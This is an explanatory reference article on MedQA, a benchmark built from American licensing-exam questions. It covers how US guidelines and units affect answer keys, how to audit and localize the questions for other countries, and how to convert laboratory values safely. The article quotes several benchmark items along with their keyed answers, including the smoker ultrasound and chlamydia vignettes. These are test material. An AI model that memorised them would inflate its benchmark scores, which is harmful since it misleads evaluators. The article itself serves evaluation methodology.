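# American assumptions in medical benchmark questions drawn from the United States licensing examination

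## MedQA and the American examination behind it

MedQA is a benchmark for language models, the AI systems that read and write text. It is a fixed set of multiple-choice medical questions with known answers, so researchers can use it to score models and compare them. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks*, count it among the most widely used benchmarks in medicine. Its English part comes from material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which leads to a first licence to practise medicine in the United States. The questions therefore contain American measurements, drug names, screening rules and law. Research groups in other countries translate them to test models in their own languages, but an answer that is right in the United States may be wrong where they want to use the model.

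### The licensing examination

In the United States, each state and territory licenses doctors through its own medical board, with its own rules. The boards share a common examination, the USMLE. According to the programme that runs it, also called USMLE, the examination began in 1992 and replaced two older routes to a licence, and every state board now accepts it. Doctors of osteopathic medicine, a separate American degree, have their own examination. The programme belongs to the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards, and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops tests.

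Several hundred volunteer biomedical scientists, teachers and clinicians from every region of the United States write the questions. At least two USMLE committees review each question and revise or discard it if it is out of date or conflicts with current medical practice. Given who sits on the committees, current practice in effect means American practice.

Candidates sit the examination in three parts, called Steps. Step 1 has about 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences and the mechanisms of disease and treatment, according to USMLE's *2026 Bulletin of Information* (2025). Step 2 Clinical Knowledge has about 318 on supervised patient care, with an emphasis on health promotion and disease prevention. Step 3, for doctors about to practise unsupervised, takes two days and has about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 or 14 simulated cases, with an emphasis on managing patients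 outside hospital. Judging by the purpose of each Step, without a count of questions, the country probably matters more in Steps 2 and 3 than in Step 1, because guidelines on prevention and management differ between countries while disease mechanisms do not.

Graduates of foreign medical schools also take the USMLE, in order to train and practise in the United States. Steps 1 and 2 count towards the certificate they need for residency training there, and candidates can sit Step 3 only in the United States and its territories. A pass is evidence that a doctor, wherever trained, knows enough for a first American licence, but the examination was not designed to assess practice in other countries, such as Sweden or Brazil.

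### The parts of a question

NBME (2021) sets out the standard form of a question in its *Item-Writing Guide*, a manual for people who write medical examinations. A question opens with a vignette, a short patient story. In the guide's own sample, a 32-year-old man has had progressive weakness in his arms and legs for four days, after an upper respiratory infection ten days earlier. The vignette gives his temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure and reports that he has no deep tendon reflexes. The lead-in, which follows the vignette, is the question itself: "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" The option set lists five diseases. The correct one, which the guide calls the keyed answer, is Guillain-Barré syndrome.

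The answer key is the option that a benchmark counts as correct for each question. A model scores a point if it picks that option and nothing if it picks another, however good its reasons.

The wrong options can be partly right. NBME asks only that experts can rank all the options on one scale, here from the least to the most likely diagnosis, and that they agree on the top one. The answer key can therefore be wrong in another country if a guideline there moves another option above the keyed one, even if the keyed option is neither false nor dangerous.

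How easily the correct answer can vary between countries depends on the kind of question. Weakness without reflexes after an infection points to Guillain-Barré syndrome in any country. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced MedQA, includes a question about which test a 67-year-old man should have when he comes to a clinic to establish care after moving from another state. He has smoked a pack a day since he was 20, feels well apart from a mild cough and frequent urination, and had a normal colonoscopy four years ago. The keyed answer is an abdominal ultrasound, rather than a colonoscopy, a prostate test or either of two other options. His symptoms don't call for an ultrasound. The answer depends on a judgement about which tests a man of his age and smoking history should get, and health systems can make that judgement differently.

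### How Jin and colleagues built MedQA

After removing duplicates, Jin and colleagues had 12,723 questions in the English part. They divided these at random into 10,178 for training models, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Most published MedQA scores refer to the 1,273 test questions or to a selection from them.

The American questions in MedQA are most probably practice questions that imitate the USMLE. Jin and colleagues write that they took problems from both real examinations and mock tests, all freely accessible online, but their supplement lists only three websites for the American part: Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. All three are study sites for students preparing for the examination. The real USMLE questions are confidential, and the programme treats even reconstructing them from memory as a violation of its rights. For Taiwan, by contrast, the researchers downloaded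 official papers from the government's examination site. The term "USMLE-derived question" covers both questions from the examination itself and questions from practice material for it.

Committees revise or discard outdated questions in the examination, but not in MedQA, whose questions have been in a public file since 2020. When MedQA is reused in another country, a question can differ from local practice because it is American or because it is old, and a reviewer has to check for both.

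To stay within the fair-use rules of copyright law, Jin and colleagues also shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, leaving four. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-option version that is also in circulation. For most purposes the deletion only makes guessing easier, but it can do more harm when MedQA is adapted for another country, because the deleted option may be the one that doctors there would choose. Anyone adapting MedQA should have the five-option version at hand.

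Chen and colleagues also sorted the test questions by Step, counting 679 for Step 1 and 594 for Steps 2 and 3. Nearly half of the test set therefore imitates the Steps on patient care, where national practice can influence the questions most.

MedQA also contains questions from the medical licensing examinations of mainland China and Taiwan. These two parts get much less attention outside China. The figures below all come from Jin and colleagues.

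| | United States | Mainland China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,723 | 34,251 | 14,123 |
| Training / development / test | 10,178 / 1,272 / 1,273 | 27,400 / 3,425 / 3,426 | 11,298 / 1,412 / 1,413 |
| Patient cases in a sample of 100 | 98 | 25 | 31 |
| Textbooks supplied as evidence | 18, in English | 33, in Chinese | the same 18 as for the United States |
| Sampled questions answerable from the textbooks | 88% | 100% | 87% |
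| Best test accuracy in 2020 | 36.7% | 70.1% | 42.0% |

(The introduction to the paper swaps the last two scores. The abstract and the results have them as above.)

Nearly all the American questions are patient cases, which have far more room for local detail than the Chinese and Taiwanese questions, most of which ask for a single piece of knowledge. In another printed example, a 27-year-old man goes to an urgent care clinic with pain on urination after a trip to Cancun, and his temperature is given as 99 F with the Celsius value in brackets. In a third, a baby weighs 9 pounds 6 ounces and the mother's glucose readings are in milligrams per decilitre. These details don't change the answer to either question, but someone preparing a foreign version has to read every line to find that out.

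MedQA includes 18 textbooks because it began as a search task, in which a system had to find passages in the books and use them to choose an option. Two doctors checked a sample of 100 American questions and judged that the books held enough evidence to answer 88. Students in Taiwan learn from the same textbooks as American students, so Jin and colleagues used the same books for the Taiwanese questions, which they translated into English with Google's translation service. The books held enough evidence to answer 87 of 100 Taiwanese questions.

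That last figure is the best evidence in the paper that medical knowledge carries over from one country's examination to another's. But the case is a favourable one, because the two examinations share one set of textbooks and only a quarter to a third of the questions are built around a patient. The overlap with the American material is likely to be smaller for a country that teaches from its own books and follows its own guidelines.

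### From 36.7% to saturation

In 2020, the best system answered 36.7% of the American test questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In 2024, Kim and colleagues cited a score of 91.1% and gave the USMLE pass mark as 60%.

The benchmark is no longer useful for ranking the strongest models. *MedQA* (2026), a public results table that the evaluation company Vals AI last updated in April 2026, lists OpenAI's o1 first with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 with 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 96.37%. The company has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it, explaining that almost all recent models exceed 95%. This is slightly overstated, since only 13 of the 95 entries do.

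Vals AI's percentages are not exactly comparable with scores on MedQA's usual test set of 1,273 questions, because Vals AI drew 2,000 questions at random from MedQA and added versions of them with racial stereotypes written in. The questions have also been public for years, and Vals AI notes that they may have been in models' training data.

Saturation makes wrong answer keys a bigger problem for foreign versions. The first and thirteenth models in the table are 1.3 percentage points apart. If 2% of the answer keys were wrong in the target country, a model that gave the locally correct answer to those questions would lose more points than separate the thirteen best models, and it would rank below a model that had memorized the American answers.

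### Other sets from the same examination

MedQA is the largest of several sets of this kind, and the same care applies to the others. Chen and colleagues collected MedBullets from posts on the study site of the same name, made between April 2022 and December 2023. It has 308 questions in the style of Steps 2 and 3, none of them in MedQA. The USMLE sample test is official study material, and the version that Kim and colleagues used has 325 questions with four to nine options each. The professional-medicine part of MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, has 272 questions. It often appears beside the others, but Kim and colleagues list it under "other exams", so an evaluator should check where its questions come from before treating them all as American.

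### Translation and localization

MedQA has been archived but is still in use. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) translated the test questions of ten English benchmarks, including MedQA and MedBullets, into Swedish. Each Swedish question keeps the original's answer options, their order and the answer key. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4, which did the translation, to preserve the medical meaning, numbers and terminology. Other models then checked for errors, and the researchers set aside questions with unresolved problems in the Swedish text, leaving 1,179 of the 1,273 from MedQA.

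This is translation in the strict sense, which puts a question into another language but keeps its facts, options and answer key. Localization changes any of these as needed so that the question and its answer are correct in another country's health system. A translator working on the question about the 67-year-old smoker would write his story in good Swedish and keep abdominal ultrasound as the correct answer. A localizer would also check what Swedish guidelines advise for a man of his age and history. If they do not advise the same test, the localizer has to change the patient or the key, or drop the question.

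The two jobs also need different reviewers. A bilingual reader who compares the Swedish text with the English can catch a wrong term or a lost negation. But the same reader will approve a faithful translation of an answer that no Swedish doctor would give, because it matches the answer key for the English question.

Molavi and colleagues wanted to measure how much accuracy a model loses when the same question is asked in Swedish, so translation was the right choice. If they had changed the facts or the answer keys, they could not have attributed a difference in scores to the language. But the Swedish score should not be read as a measure of how well a model knows Swedish medicine. According to NBME's guide, a test exists to support conclusions about a wider field of knowledge, and its makers should state what that field is. For the USMLE, the field is medicine as a newly licensed doctor practises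 it in the United States. That includes American screening rules and consent law, since a doctor in Ohio has to know both.

The guide also shows that a question can depend on a country it does not name. One of its flawed examples asks whether the incidence of cystic fibrosis is 1 in 2,000. NBME explains that experts could not judge the statement as it stands and would want to know more: "Is this in the United States?" A candidate sitting the USMLE can usually assume that it is, but a model given a USMLE vignette in Swedish, with no mention of where the patient lives, has to guess which country's medicine the answer key follows.

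## Finding American content in a question and sorting it by its effect on the answer

American wording is easy to find and often doesn't affect the answer, but a question without any can still have an answer based on American advice. In MedQA's question about the 67-year-old smoker, a search for "state" would find that he moved from another state, which is irrelevant to the answer. Nothing in the text shows that the test marked correct follows American advice. An audit therefore has to identify what is American in each question and separately check whether the answer key still holds in the target country.

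### Three kinds of American content

American content in a question can be sorted into three kinds by what happens to the answer key when the patient is moved to the target country. The scheme was devised for this reference, not taken from a published standard. Finer schemes are possible (one Japanese adaptation project uses 14 tags), but three kinds are enough to decide what to do with a question.

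| Kind | Answer key in the target country | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible detail | Still correct | Convert the unit, or replace the detail with a local equivalent |
| Country-dependent answer | Wrong, or no longer the best option | Re-key if the best local option is on the list, otherwise rewrite |
| Question without a local counterpart | Meaningless, because the institution or rule does not exist there | Drop |

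A temperature in Fahrenheit can be converted to Celsius. Rewording can't adapt a question about who qualifies for Medicare, the American federal health insurance for older people, to most other countries, because they have no local counterpart to it.

Changing which option is marked correct takes less effort than rewriting the question, but it works only if the option local doctors would choose is already listed or was the one deleted to make the four-option version.

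A single question can contain more than one kind of American content, so it makes sense to settle the answer key first and convert the details afterwards. That way, the evaluator doesn't convert the units in a question that will be dropped. Dropping questions also changes the test, so if the local version loses 40 questions, the evaluator should remove the same 40 from the English version before comparing scores, as Molavi and colleagues did with the questions they set aside.

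### Search, tagging and the clinician's question

The audit starts with a text search. Useful terms include American units (mg/dL, pounds, inches, a number followed by F), drug names such as acetaminophen, agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, insurance programmes, the names of states and cities, and "urgent care". The lead-ins are also worth searching for phrases such as "screening", "vaccine" and "next step in management", because national guidelines most often decide the answers to questions containing them.

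The search takes seconds and costs nothing, but it finds only the words on the list. It also produces many false hits, such as "state" in "mental state". It misses every question in which the American element is a medical judgement expressed in ordinary medical language.

A language model then tags the candidates. The evaluator gives it the vignette, the options, the answer key and the name of the target country. For each American detail, the model should copy out the exact words and propose which of the three kinds it is and which local guideline or rule applies. The test set has only 1,273 questions, so the model should also read those without a search hit, because no later step will find what the search missed.

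*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 professionals in medicine, language technology and anthropology on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the setting. Models asked to answer in the role of those professionals overestimated how many of the medical and language-technology respondents preferred the same answer everywhere. The study did not test tagging, but it suggests that a model may too readily treat an American answer as universal. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Zeng and others, in which ChatGPT did not reliably adapt its bowel cancer screening recommendations to the country. A model's tag can therefore add a question to the clinician's list, but a question should not be cleared just because it has no tag.

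A clinician who practises in the target country should make this decision by asking of each item, "If this patient lived here, would the same option be best?" Ideally, the clinician picks an option before seeing the answer key, because it's easy to agree with a key that looks reasonable. If the answer is "no", the clinician should also note the local guideline, its date, and whether the American key is still right in the United States. This last note helps readers distinguish answers that depend on the country from answers that are out of date.

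The test question is worded to ask the clinician about clinical practice, rather than whether answers should vary between languages at all. Bui and colleagues found no strong consensus on that principle among their 170 medical respondents in Germany, Spain and the United States, but two doctors who disagree about it can still agree on which test a German patient should have next.

*AfriMed-QA* (2024) is a precedent for asking clinicians. Its medical questions came mostly from contributors in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana, and clinicians rated whether a question required African local expertise. That rating differs from the test question because it covers a continent and because a question can require local expertise without having a different answer elsewhere. Most translated benchmarks have no such step. Bui and colleagues describe two made by translating a Spanish licensing examination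 into four languages and keeping the Spanish doctors' answers without consulting doctors in other countries.

The clinician misses things too, because no single doctor knows the current guidelines in every specialty the USMLE covers. Some doctors will report their own habits as national practice, and doctors who trained on American textbooks may not notice that an answer is American. A second clinician should review every "no" and a random portion of the "yes" answers, and a specialist should settle any disagreements.

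### Two questions taken through the audit

The 27-year-old man with painful urination, an example from Jin and colleagues, is a good case to start with because its American content is almost all superficial. The details to check are the urgent care clinic (an American type of walk-in practice), the Fahrenheit temperature and the trip to Cancun, where he had unprotected sex with a woman he met in a bar. His urine contains white blood cells, and the culture is negative. The options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis* (the keyed answer), lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis.

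A text search finds the clinic and the Fahrenheit value. A list of American places would miss Cancun, which is in Mexico, but a model asked for American details may well tag it as a typical holiday for young Americans. The clinician then answers yes to the test question, because white cells in the urine with a negative culture point to chlamydia in this patient wherever he lives. A routine urine culture does not grow the organism.

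All three details are therefore convertible. The clinic becomes whatever service local patients use for a problem that can't wait a week. The Fahrenheit value can be deleted, since the Celsius value is already there. Cancun can stay or be replaced with a resort that local people visit, but not one where tuberculosis is common, because that would make a wrong option more attractive. After any such replacement, the clinician should answer the test question again.

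The result depends on the lead-in as much as on the story. If the question had been which antibiotic to give this man, or whether his doctor had to notify the health authorities, the answer for the same vignette could have depended on the country.

The contrasting item is invented but based on a real difference between guidelines. Bui and colleagues compare how doctors decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a fracture-risk calculator that uses about ten variables. The guideline in German-speaking countries has its own calculator, which uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables.

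In another example, a 68-year-old woman comes for the result of a bone density scan, which is low but not low enough for osteoporosis. She has never broken a bone, but she has fallen twice in the past year. The question is what her doctor should do next, and the options are to start a drug, repeat the scan in two years, order an X-ray of the hip or refer her to a surgeon. Suppose that the FRAX risk calculator leaves out falls and puts her below the American threshold for treatment, while the German calculator counts them and puts her above the German one. The correct answer in the United States would then be to repeat the scan, and in Germany it would be to start the drug.

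A text search finds nothing in this vignette because it has no American unit, place, brand or institution. A fluent German translation would read as if a German doctor had written it. A model might tag it if its training data covered both guidelines. A clinician who uses the German calculator would catch the problem, and could fix it by changing the answer key because the drug is already an option. If the question had instead asked which calculator to use, with FRAX as the correct answer and no German calculator among the options, it would need rewriting.

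### What Global MMLU counted

No one appears to have published a count of the MedQA questions whose answers depend on the country. Bui and colleagues reviewed work on medical questions in several languages and found no benchmark that separates questions with the same answer everywhere from those whose answer may vary from place to place.

The 94 MedQA questions that Molavi and colleagues set aside cannot replace an audit of American content, because the problems lay in the Swedish wording. The researchers' checks also tended to preserve American content. Their software restored units that appeared in the English version of a question but were missing from the Swedish, which is correct for a translation. It did so 138 times across the ten benchmarks.

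Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) come closest to a count in *Global MMLU*, which examines the general knowledge benchmark MMLU. They drew 50 questions at random from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. About 200 paid and volunteer annotators read the questions in English and marked whether a correct answer required cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. At least three people read each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them gave it.

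The annotators marked 792 questions (28%). Of these, 54.7% needed only regional knowledge and 32.7% needed only cultural knowledge. When the annotators named a region, it was North America in 64.5% of cases and Europe in 20.4%. They also found that only 2.4% of answers change with time.

Medicine looks much better than average. The annotators marked 19 of 350 questions in seven medical subjects, or 5.4%, compared with 68% in the humanities. They marked none of the 50 questions in the clinical knowledge subject.

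The 5.4% figure should not be applied to MedQA. The seven subjects include nutrition, virology and human aging, and only one, professional medicine, resembles the USMLE. The annotators also used a different definition. Their instructions list imperial units and laws as examples of regional knowledge, but not clinical guidelines, and Singh and colleagues don't mention medical training as a requirement for annotators. Annotators following these instructions could mark a question as regional because it uses pounds and inches, even if its answer holds everywhere, and leave unmarked a question whose answer follows an American screening guideline. The true share of country-dependent answers could therefore be higher or lower than 5.4%.

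Singh and colleagues also ranked 14 models in each language, first on the whole annotated sample and then separately on the marked and unmarked questions. On the unmarked questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, moving a total of 3.7 positions. On the marked questions, an average of 5.7 models moved a total of 7.3 positions. The researchers conclude that developers should report the two scores separately.

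This is reasonable advice, but the numbers make the effect of culture look larger than it is. The unmarked questions make up 72% of the whole sample, so a ranking based on them will almost inevitably resemble the overall ranking. The marked set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and 56% of it comes from the humanities, compared with 10% of the unmarked set. The paper also reports results for a smaller version with 200 marked and 200 unmarked questions per language and a more even mix of subjects, and these still varied more on the marked questions. The comparison is very weak evidence about medicine either way, since only 19 of the 792 marked questions are medical and they have no separate ranking.

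*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) gives another reason to think that MedQA contains fewer country-dependent answers than everyday practice does. It reports a comparison of MedQA questions with doctors' notes from hospital wards and outpatient clinics. MedQA leaned disproportionately towards diagnosis and away from treatment, which varies more between countries. A low share of affected questions in MedQA would therefore not prove that a model trained on American medicine is safe to use elsewhere.

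### Estimating the share from a random sample

At three minutes per question, a clinician needs about 64 hours to review all 1,273 questions in the test set and ten hours to review 200. A random sample is therefore the sensible way to find out whether a full audit is worth the money. The sample has to come from the whole test set, including questions that neither the search nor the model flagged, and the clinician should not know which ones were flagged.

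Suppose the clinician finds 18 country-dependent answers in a sample of 200 (an invented figure). The estimated share p is 18/200, or 9%. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a sample of n questions is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p(1 − p)/n is 0.09 × 0.91/200, or 0.00041. Its square root is 0.0202, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.040. The interval runs from 5% to 13%.

This formula is unreliable when the count is small, and after a count of zero it gives an interval of no width at all. Wilson's interval behaves better and is hardly more work. With z = 1.96, it is

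(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 in 200, this comes to (0.0996 ± 0.0408)/1.0192, or 5.8% to 13.8%, which is 73 to 175 questions in the full test set. The next table gives Wilson's interval for the same 9% at three sample sizes.

| Sample | Country-dependent answers found | 95% interval | Questions among 1,273 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% | 61 to 207 |
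| 200 | 18 | 5.8% to 13.8% | 73 to 175 |
| 400 | 36 | 6.6% to 12.2% | 84 to 155 |

Doubling the sample from 200 to 400 costs another ten hours and narrows the interval by less than a third. (The intervals are slightly too wide, because the formula assumes a sample from a very large set and 400 is nearly a third of this one. The error is on the cautious side.)

If the clinician finds none in n questions, the true share can still be as high as about 3/n. Singh and colleagues report zero in 50 for clinical knowledge, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%.

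Splitting the sample by Step is useful if the copy of MedQA has the labels. A sample of 200 in proportion to the counts by Chen and colleagues would have 107 questions from Step 1 and 93 from Steps 2 and 3. If 4 of the Step 1 questions and 14 of the Step 2 and 3 questions were affected, the shares would be 3.7% (1.5% to 9.2%) and 15.1% (9.2% to 23.7%). An evaluator with a small budget would then audit all the Step 2 and 3 questions, which are on patient care, and leave the rest for later.

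The same sample shows how many such questions the search and the model miss. If they had flagged 13 of the 18 affected questions, the other 5 would be 2.5% of the sample, with an interval of 1.1% to 5.7%. An audit that sent only flagged questions to the clinician would leave between 14 and 73 wrong answer keys in the test set. Even a 2.5% rate of wrong keys is enough to change a ranking of the strongest models, so an evaluator who wants to rank those models should have the clinician read every question.

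## Converting laboratory values and other measurements

In most questions, units can be converted without changing the correct answer. For example, a blood glucose of 180 mg/dL can become 10 mmol/L. Conversion is riskier when the answer depends on a calculation, a diagnostic threshold or a normal range. A small error in these questions makes the patient sicker or healthier than the question writer intended, and the keyed answer may no longer be correct.

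### Weighing molecules and counting them

Most American laboratories report glucose by weight, in milligrams per decilitre (a tenth of a litre), while British laboratories report it by number of molecules, in millimoles per litre. A mole is a fixed number of molecules, so its weight depends on the substance. A mole of glucose weighs 180 g, so 180 mg/dL of glucose is 10 mmol/L. A mole of cholesterol weighs 387 g, so 180 mg/dL of cholesterol is only 4.7 mmol/L. A conversion program therefore needs the substance as well as the unit, a problem that *Automatic detection and resolution of measurement-unit conflicts in aggregated data* describes for hospital records.

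Moles suit chemistry better because molecules react in fixed numbers, whatever they weigh. International federations of chemists recommended them for laboratory reports in 1967, and the World Health Organization followed in 1977. In *A Protocol for the Conversion of Clinical Laboratory data*, Lehmann, Worth and Zinder (1989) put uptake at virtually 100% in Switzerland, 20% in Italy and 5% in Germany. Canada converted in 1982.

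The United States also came close to adopting SI units. According to *On the shift to medical SI units* (1987), the American Medical Association called for conversion in December 1984, and 13 major American journals announced that they would start switching in 1987. But American laboratories still report most results in conventional units, according to Merck Manuals' *Unit of Measure Conversions* (2025).

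### Which units the target country uses

Italy and Japan report glucose in mg/dL, as the United States does, although Merck Manuals states that the rest of the world uses SI units. An evaluator who relied on that statement and converted glucose values for either country would produce a question that looks foreign to doctors there.

Zaninotto, Agnello and colleagues, writing for the European federation of laboratory medicine in *Is it feasible for European laboratories to use SI units*, describe conventional units as "deeply rooted" in some countries. In a 2023 survey, Italy was among the countries where only 25–50% of laboratories had adopted SI units. *Measurement Unit & Quantity Help*, a page by the glucose-meter maker Sinocare, quotes national health bodies that use mg/dL for glucose in Spain, Italy and Germany and mmol/L in the United Kingdom. The French body uses grams per litre, giving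 the threshold for diabetes as 1.26 g/L, with 7.0 mmol/L in brackets. A French version of a question may therefore need a unit that is neither American nor SI.

The evidence for other countries is thinner. Keto-Mojo's *Glucose Measurement Units by Country (mmol/L vs mg/dL)* (2020), another meter seller's list, gives mg/dL for Austria, Belgium, Poland and Portugal, and both units for Germany. Super Global Calculator's *Blood Sugar Converter* gives mg/dL for Japan. A calculator website is a weak source, but a Japanese laboratory report would settle the question.

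The customary unit also varies from test to test within a country. Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) is haemoglobin with sugar attached, and its level reflects a patient's average glucose over the past two or three months. American laboratories report it as a percentage. The United Kingdom changed to millimoles per mole, and Zaninotto and colleagues cite data from before and after the change that showed no harm to patients. ADLM, an American association of laboratory specialists, attributes the preference for percentages to a large 1993 trial that proved the test's value and reported results as percentages. Many patients know their target, usually 7%. Even in Europe, the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guidelines print HbA1c as a percentage first, although they put SI units first for cholesterol.

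Enzymes and blood gases are further exceptions. Most countries report enzymes in units per litre, but Czech laboratories use microkatals, each equal to 60 units. The Royal College's *Clinical Laboratory Tests*, a table for Canadian specialist examinations, lists the pressure of carbon dioxide in millimetres of mercury even in its SI column.

A localized version should use the target country's units, although Molavi and colleagues kept every source unit in their Swedish translation. The safest way to find the local units is to ask a hospital laboratory in that country for a recent blank report and copy the unit listed for each test.

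### Conversion factors, checked against NBME's ranges

NBME's *Laboratory Values* gives the normal ranges for its examinations in both American and SI units. The next table compares its SI figures with exact conversions of its American ones.

| Test | Conversion | NBME's American range | NBME's SI range | Exact conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, fasting | mg/dL ÷ 18.02 = mmol/L | 70–100 | 3.8–5.6 | 3.89–5.55 |
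| Creatinine | mg/dL × 88.4 = µmol/L | 0.6–1.2 | 53–106 | 53.0–106.1 |
| Urea nitrogen to urea | mg/dL ÷ 2.80 = mmol/L | 7–18 | 2.5–6.4 | 2.50–6.43 |
| Calcium | mg/dL ÷ 4.01 = mmol/L | 8.4–10.2 | 2.1–2.6 | 2.10–2.55 |
| Total cholesterol | mg/dL ÷ 38.67 = mmol/L | below 200 | below 5.2 | below 5.17 |
| LDL cholesterol | mg/dL ÷ 38.67 = mmol/L | below 160 | below 4.2 | below 4.14 |
| Total bilirubin | mg/dL × 17.1 = µmol/L | 0.1–1.0 | 2–17 | 1.7–17.1 |
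| Haemoglobin, men | g/dL × 10 = g/L | 13.5–17.5 | 135–175 | 135–175 |
| HbA1c | (% − 2.15) × 10.93 = mmol/mol | up to 6% | up to 42 | up to 42.1 |
| Magnesium | mg/dL × 0.411 = mmol/L | 1.5–2.0 | 0.75–1.0 | 0.62–0.82 |

Most rows agree, but several are slightly off. A glucose of 70 mg/dL rounds to 3.9 mmol/L, not 3.8. Alberta Health Services' *ENPEP Blood Glucose Conversion Quick Reference* (2025), a chart for Canadian nurses, also gives 3.9. The upper limits for calcium and LDL cholesterol should round to 2.5 and 4.1.

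The magnesium row is wrong by about a fifth. Its SI figures would be correct if the American ones were in milliequivalents per litre, and they were probably converted from that unit. Suppose a vignette gives a magnesium of 1.6 mg/dL, which is normal in NBME's American column. This converts to 0.66 mmol/L, which is below the SI column's lower limit of 0.75. An evaluator who relied on the SI column would wrongly conclude that the patient has a magnesium deficiency, which could explain cramps or an abnormal heart rhythm.

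Canada's table has the same fault in its magnesium row and a worse one in its bilirubin figures for newborns, where the Royal College gives 1.7 µmol/L as the equivalent of 1.0 mg/dL. The correct value is 17 µmol/L. Evaluators should therefore use the conversion factor and never copy matching pairs from a printed table.

HbA1c needs extra care because converting it from a percentage to mmol/mol means subtracting a constant before multiplying. The diagnostic threshold of 6.5% becomes (6.5 − 2.15) × 10.93, or 48 mmol/mol. A change in HbA1c needs only the multiplication, because the constant cancels out, so a fall of one percentage point is about 11 mmol/mol. Putting "1%" into the full formula gives −12.6, which would turn the fall into a rise.

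### When the formula has to change too

Some questions require the candidate to put the numbers into a formula. The formula's constants depend on the units, so they have to change when the numbers are converted.

Osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, is the simplest case. The American formula is

osmolality = 2 × sodium + glucose/18 + urea nitrogen/2.8

With sodium 140 mEq/L, glucose 180 mg/dL and urea nitrogen 28 mg/dL, this gives 280 + 10 + 10 = 300. The divisors do nothing except turn milligrams into millimoles. In SI units the glucose is already 10 and the urea already 10, so the formula is 2 × sodium + glucose + urea, and the result is again 300. (Sodium keeps its number because one milliequivalent of it is one millimole.)

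If someone converts the values but keeps the American formula, the calculated osmolality is 280 + 0.6 + 3.6, or 284, instead of 300. NBME's normal range is 275–295, so a high osmolality appears normal. The mistake matters most when the question also gives a measured osmolality, say 302. The gap between the measured and calculated values should be 2, which is unremarkable, but the mistake makes it 18, which would make a doctor suspect poisoning with methanol or antifreeze.

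Corrected calcium has a constant that is easier to overlook. About half the calcium in blood is attached to the protein albumin, so a patient with little albumin has a low total calcium even when the active part is normal. American students learn to add 0.8 mg/dL for every g/dL of albumin below 4.0. With calcium 8.0 mg/dL and albumin 2.0 g/dL, the corrected value is

8.0 + 0.8 × (4.0 − 2.0) = 9.6 mg/dL

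In SI units the same patient has calcium 2.00 mmol/L and albumin 20 g/L. The constant becomes 0.02 and normal albumin becomes 40:

2.00 + 0.02 × (40 − 20) = 2.40 mmol/L

Both results are normal. But if only the calcium is converted to SI units, adding the 1.6 from the mg/dL correction to 2.00 gives 3.6 mmol/L, a dangerously high calcium level. The answer "no treatment needed" would then seem negligent.

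Laboratories can estimate LDL cholesterol by subtracting HDL cholesterol and a fraction of the triglycerides from total cholesterol. The fraction is 1/5 in mg/dL and 1/2.2 in mmol/L because triglycerides and cholesterol have different molar masses and therefore different conversion factors.

Ratios are the hardest to spot because they have no unit, so a text search for units would miss an option such as "a ratio above 20". American students are taught that a urea nitrogen more than 20 times the creatinine points to dehydration rather than kidney disease. A patient with urea nitrogen of 28 mg/dL and creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has a ratio of 23. In molar units, the same patient has urea of 10 mmol/L and creatinine of 0.106 mmol/L, a ratio of 94, and the equivalent threshold is about 81.

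The formula rarely appears in the vignette. It is more likely to be in the explanation that accompanies some benchmark questions, in worked examples that the evaluator puts before the question, or in the American textbooks supplied with MedQA. A model that retrieves an American formula from those books will apply it to SI values unless something makes it check the units. *MeNTi* (2024), a system in which a model uses medical calculators, includes such a check. The model compares the unit of every input with the unit the calculator expects and uses a separate tool to convert any values that don't match.

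### Errors that change the answer

A fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL or more indicates diabetes, and the threshold in SI units is 7.0 mmol/L. Converting 126 mg/dL gives 6.994 mmol/L, which rounds to 7.0 at one decimal place but to 6.99 at two, so a careful reader could conclude that the patient just misses the diagnosis. Rounding to whole numbers is worse, since 120 mg/dL (6.7 mmol/L) becomes 7 and appears to meet the threshold.

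*TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, includes rules for converting units in test data that also suit medical questions. The rules prohibit rounding that moves a value across a threshold. They also require a record of the formula, factor and precision, and a check by converting back. If a glucose of 120 mg/dL has been rounded to 7 mmol/L, converting back gives 126 mg/dL and reveals the error. The check needs a tolerance of 1 mg/dL because 0.1 mmol/L of glucose equals 1.8 mg/dL, so 125 mg/dL correctly converted to 6.9 mmol/L comes back as 124 mg/dL.

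Confusing urea with urea nitrogen is just as harmful, even when the unit stays the same. American laboratories report only the nitrogen in urea, which is 28/60 of the molecule by mass, so 28 mg/dL of urea nitrogen equals 60 mg/dL of urea. If a translator writes "urea 28 mg/dL" for a country that reports whole urea in mg/dL, that value is equivalent to only 13 mg/dL of urea nitrogen, well inside NBME's normal range of 7–18. A patient with failing kidneys then appears to have a normal result, and the bilingual reviewer may miss the error because the number is the same in both texts.

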